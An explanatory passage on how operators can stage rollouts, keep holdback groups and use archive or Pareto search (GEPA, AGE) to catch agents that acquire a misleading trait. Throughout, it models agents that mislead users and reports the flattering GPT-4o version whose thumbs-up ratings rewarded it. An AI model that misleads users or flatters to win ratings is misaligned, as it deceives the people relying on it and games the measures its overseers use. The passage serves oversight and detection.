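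Staging reduces the harm done after detection, regardless of where the operator directs the audits. If the operator takes a week to decide what to do, carriers commit another 2,000 misleading acts in that time if the rollout has paused at 1%, and another 200,000 if it is complete.

### Holdback groups

The operator can also leave a few agents on the old version after updating the rest. This holdback group keeps the new version's frequency at, say, 99% for months, so the operator can go on comparing the two versions under the same conditions.

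A small holdback group takes much longer to reveal small differences than large ones. If 100 held-back agents do 10,000 tasks a week and users complain about 4% of them, the group's weekly complaint rate has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points. A trait that adds 1 point to complaints in the rest of the fleet would stand out in the first week. A trait that adds 0.1 points would take about 15 weeks to reach two standard errors. Holding back 5% of the fleet, or 500 agents, would shorten this to about three weeks, but those agents would miss any improvement in the new version.

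Besides complaints, the operator could compare other outcomes, such as how much of the software each group reported as finished actually works six months later. These figures are calculations, not results from a real fleet. Cloudflare, Anthropic and OpenAI don't mention keeping a holdback group in their accounts of the incidents discussed here.

### Faults that pass every stage

Some faults take time to appear. The Claude Code fault that made the agent forgetful affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, so a half-hour stage could not have exposed it, however many audits it included. Anthropic has since promised soak periods and gradual rollouts for changes that might make the agent less capable. It also wants more of its staff to use exactly the same version as the public.

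Suppose a trait appears only after an agent has run the new version for 30 days, perhaps because its stored notes have to build up first. With week-long stages, the rollout finishes on day 21 with no sign of trouble. The first 100 agents begin to mislead people on day 30, the next 900 on day 37, 4,000 more on day 44 and the rest on day 51. An operator who keeps auditing the first group after the rollout ends can still restore the old version before the other 99% of the fleet shows the trait.

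Overlapping rollouts can also hide the cause of a fault. Each of Anthropic's three changes to Claude Code affected a different part of its traffic on a different schedule, and together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. If three rollouts have each reached half of the fleet independently, agents are running eight combinations of old and new parts, with about 1,250 agents on each. The operator can separate the effects only by recording which combination produced each result. Cloudflare's Workers service started more than 50 rollouts in one week, and some ran in parallel, so such overlap is routine for a busy operator.

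A gate can also miss a bad trait if it relies on the same flawed measure that favored the trait during training. OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to help train the flattering version of GPT-4o, and these ratings are also among the measures it uses in A/B tests before a release.

Suppose users rate every task and flattery raises the share of thumbs-up ratings from 70% to 72%. The new version is ahead by more than four standard errors at the 1% stage and by about 13 at the 10% stage, so the operator becomes more confident at every stage that the flattering version is better. To catch the trait, at least one gate has to use evidence that was not used to choose the winner, such as an independent check of whether the advice was sound.

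### Archives and quality-diversity search

A staged rollout only postpones the loss of the old version. Some search methods keep several versions so that the search can return to one that scored poorly at first. The simplest way is to keep an archive, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does.

Quality-diversity search sorts candidates into categories by behavior and keeps the best one in each. For example, it might sort coding agents by how long their reports are and how often they run tests. An agent that writes short reports and runs many tests then competes only with others like it, and the search keeps the best of them even if every agent in another category scores higher.

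Keeping the best agent in each category can protect an honest agent, but only if the categories separate honest agents from misleading ones. If one category is for agents that list their unfinished work, the best of those agents survives even if evaluators give it lower scores than other agents. If the categories depend only on report length and the number of tests, a misleading agent may win every one.

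### Pareto selection in GEPA

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) introduced a prompt-improving program that uses individual tasks in place of categories. The program starts with a pool of one prompt and repeatedly chooses a prompt from the pool to improve. It tries the chosen prompt on a few tasks, then a language model reads the records of those attempts and rewrites the prompt. If the new version does better on the same tasks, the program adds it to the pool and scores it on a separate validation set.

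To choose the next prompt to improve, the program finds the prompts with the best score on each validation task. It drops any prompt that another one dominates, meaning that the other is at least as good on every task and better on at least one. It then picks among the rest at random, with chances proportional to the number of tasks on which each one is best or tied for best. Suppose there are three prompts and four tasks:

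| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | Solved | Solved | Solved | Failed | 75% |
| Prompt B | Failed | Failed | Failed | Solved | 25% |
| Prompt C | Solved | Solved | Failed | Failed | 0% |

The search drops prompt C, even though it solves twice as many tasks as B, because A solves everything that C solves and more. B stays because it is the only prompt that solves task 4, and the search may be able to build on whatever lets it do so.

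Agrawal and colleagues compared this rule with two others on four benchmarks, using the small language model Qwen3 8B:

| How the program chooses a prompt to improve | Average score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| No improvement (original prompt) | 48.8 | – |
| Always the top scorer | 54.9 | 6.1 |
| From the top four | 54.0 | 5.1 |
| Pareto selection | 61.3 | 12.4 |

Keeping the four highest-scoring prompts was no better than keeping one. Agrawal and colleagues observed that when a search always developed the top-scoring prompt, it improved immediately and then stalled, using its remaining attempts on variations of a single prompt.

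The program can also combine parts of prompts from different lines of descent. On a broader set of six benchmarks, combining prompts raised the average gain from 12.2 to 13.3 points for the model GPT-4.1 Mini but lowered it from 9.6 to 7.2 for Qwen3 8B. Agrawal and colleagues think the program may have combined prompts at the wrong time for Qwen3 8B, since combining should work best once separate lines have developed different improvements.

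Most of the search's task attempts go to scoring prompts on the validation set. With Qwen3 8B, the program used about 3,900 attempts per benchmark on average, compared with 24,000 for a reinforcement learning method. It needed only 79 to 737 attempts on training tasks, the ones it learns from, to reach its best performance.

At the end of the search, the program still returns only the one prompt with the best average score.

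### An independent test with less favourable results

In *Beneath the Surface*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested GEPA and three other methods on longer agent tasks with a newer model, GPT-5.4. They ran each method on two kinds of agent and two benchmarks, one of banking tasks and one of work in a computer terminal. They then gave each of the 16 winners eight attempts at every task.

GEPA changed the average success rate by +0.8, −0.8, +2.7 and −1.8 percentage points. None of these changes clearly differs from zero, given how much the results varied between attempts. GEPA's searches also cost 1.5 to 2.6 times as much as those of the other three methods. These results are a reason not to expect a 12-point gain from Pareto selection in a current agent. They don't contradict the results of Agrawal and colleagues, who used weaker models and shorter tasks, where there may have been more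 for a better prompt to correct.

Other results from the same experiments give some support to keeping variants. In one comparison, the winner's success rate was 5.2 points higher than the original agent's. The winner solved 13 tasks that the original had failed in all eight attempts, but never solved ten that the original had solved. All 16 winners gained some tasks and lost others. Some of this turnover must be luck, but where the losses are real, an operator who discards the old version loses those abilities.

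The researchers also used the same process to make three modified agents from each of the four methods' winners. The highest-scoring winner did not produce the greatest average improvement in any of the four comparisons, which may partly be because weak agents have more room to improve. The methods' usual selection rules picked the best parent less often than random choice on the banking tasks, but more than twice as often as random choice on the terminal tasks.

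Stricter admission rules can discard good candidates. Wang and colleagues re-examined 16 pools of candidates from their searches. The methods' own rules had kept the best candidate in 15 pools, but a rule that also limited how much worse a new candidate could do on old tasks kept it in only six. A strict check in a staged rollout could reject useful versions in the same way, though these rules were for choosing what a search kept, not what users received.

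Wang and colleagues then designed their own method, AGE, which gained 3.5 to 7.9 points at roughly 50–60% of GEPA's cost. AGE always develops the agent with the highest score and, when several are tied, picks the one that has lost the fewest old abilities. So the best results in this study came from a method that gives less weight to diversity than GEPA does. But the researchers designed AGE after studying earlier runs on the same benchmarks, so the comparison may favour it.

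### Several versions in one fleet

An operator can also keep several variants in the fleet itself, for example by installing each of the three best candidates on a third of the agents. In the earlier model with 100 candidates, the winner had a 14.5% chance of carrying the misleading trait. If the three versions each had that chance independently, the possible outcomes would be:

| | One version everywhere | Three versions |
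|---|---|---|
| No agent has the trait | 85.5% | 62.5% |
| Some agents have it | 0% | 37.2% |
| Every agent has it | 14.5% | 0.3% |
| Average share of agents with it | 14.5% | 14.5% |

Using three versions doesn't lower the average number of carriers. The fleet is more likely to contain some carriers but much less likely to consist entirely of them, and the operator usually has agents without the trait for comparison. This benefit shrinks if the versions aren't independent, for instance because they share a base model that causes the trait.

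Keeping the top three variants instead of only the best lowers the average score. The best of 100 candidates scores about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, while the top three average about 2.2. If a standard deviation is 4 percentage points, as before, the difference is about 1.2 points on the test. The actual loss of performance is probably smaller, because some of the top scorer's lead is luck.

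### When to replace everything at once

Each version in use adds testing and repair work. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware and says any change to its infrastructure needs careful validation on every platform and in every configuration. Its fix for the routing error of August 2025 took two weeks to reach the last affected platform. If an operator with three platforms kept four versions of an agent in use, a change that needs three rounds of validation with one version would need twelve.

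A slow rollout is most harmful when the old version is the dangerous one. Suppose every agent misleads people in 20% of tasks and the operator has a replacement ready that never does. With week-long stages at 1%, 10% and 50%, the old version does as much work before the rollout is complete as the whole fleet does in 2.39 weeks, and it misleads people in about 478,000 tasks. Replacing every agent at once would prevent all of these cases. With hour-long stages, the number falls to about 2,800 if the agents work around the clock. Hour-long stages would leave enough time to catch a replacement that crashes, but not one that fails after a month.

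Cloudflare's outage of 5 December 2025 happened while the company was gradually rolling out an urgent change to inspect a larger part of each incoming request. The change was meant to protect customers from a critical vulnerability in React Server Components, software that many websites use. During the rollout, engineers noticed that an internal testing tool didn't support the new setting, so they turned the tool off through a system that applied changes immediately instead of in stages. According to Cyber Daily, this second change triggered an old bug, and many web requests failed until Cloudflare reversed it 25 minutes later. The engineers had expected the second change to have no effect on customers, so they saw little reason to be careful with it.

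OpenAI used both speeds when it withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o. It quickly changed the model's instructions, then gradually restored the old version over a day to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems.
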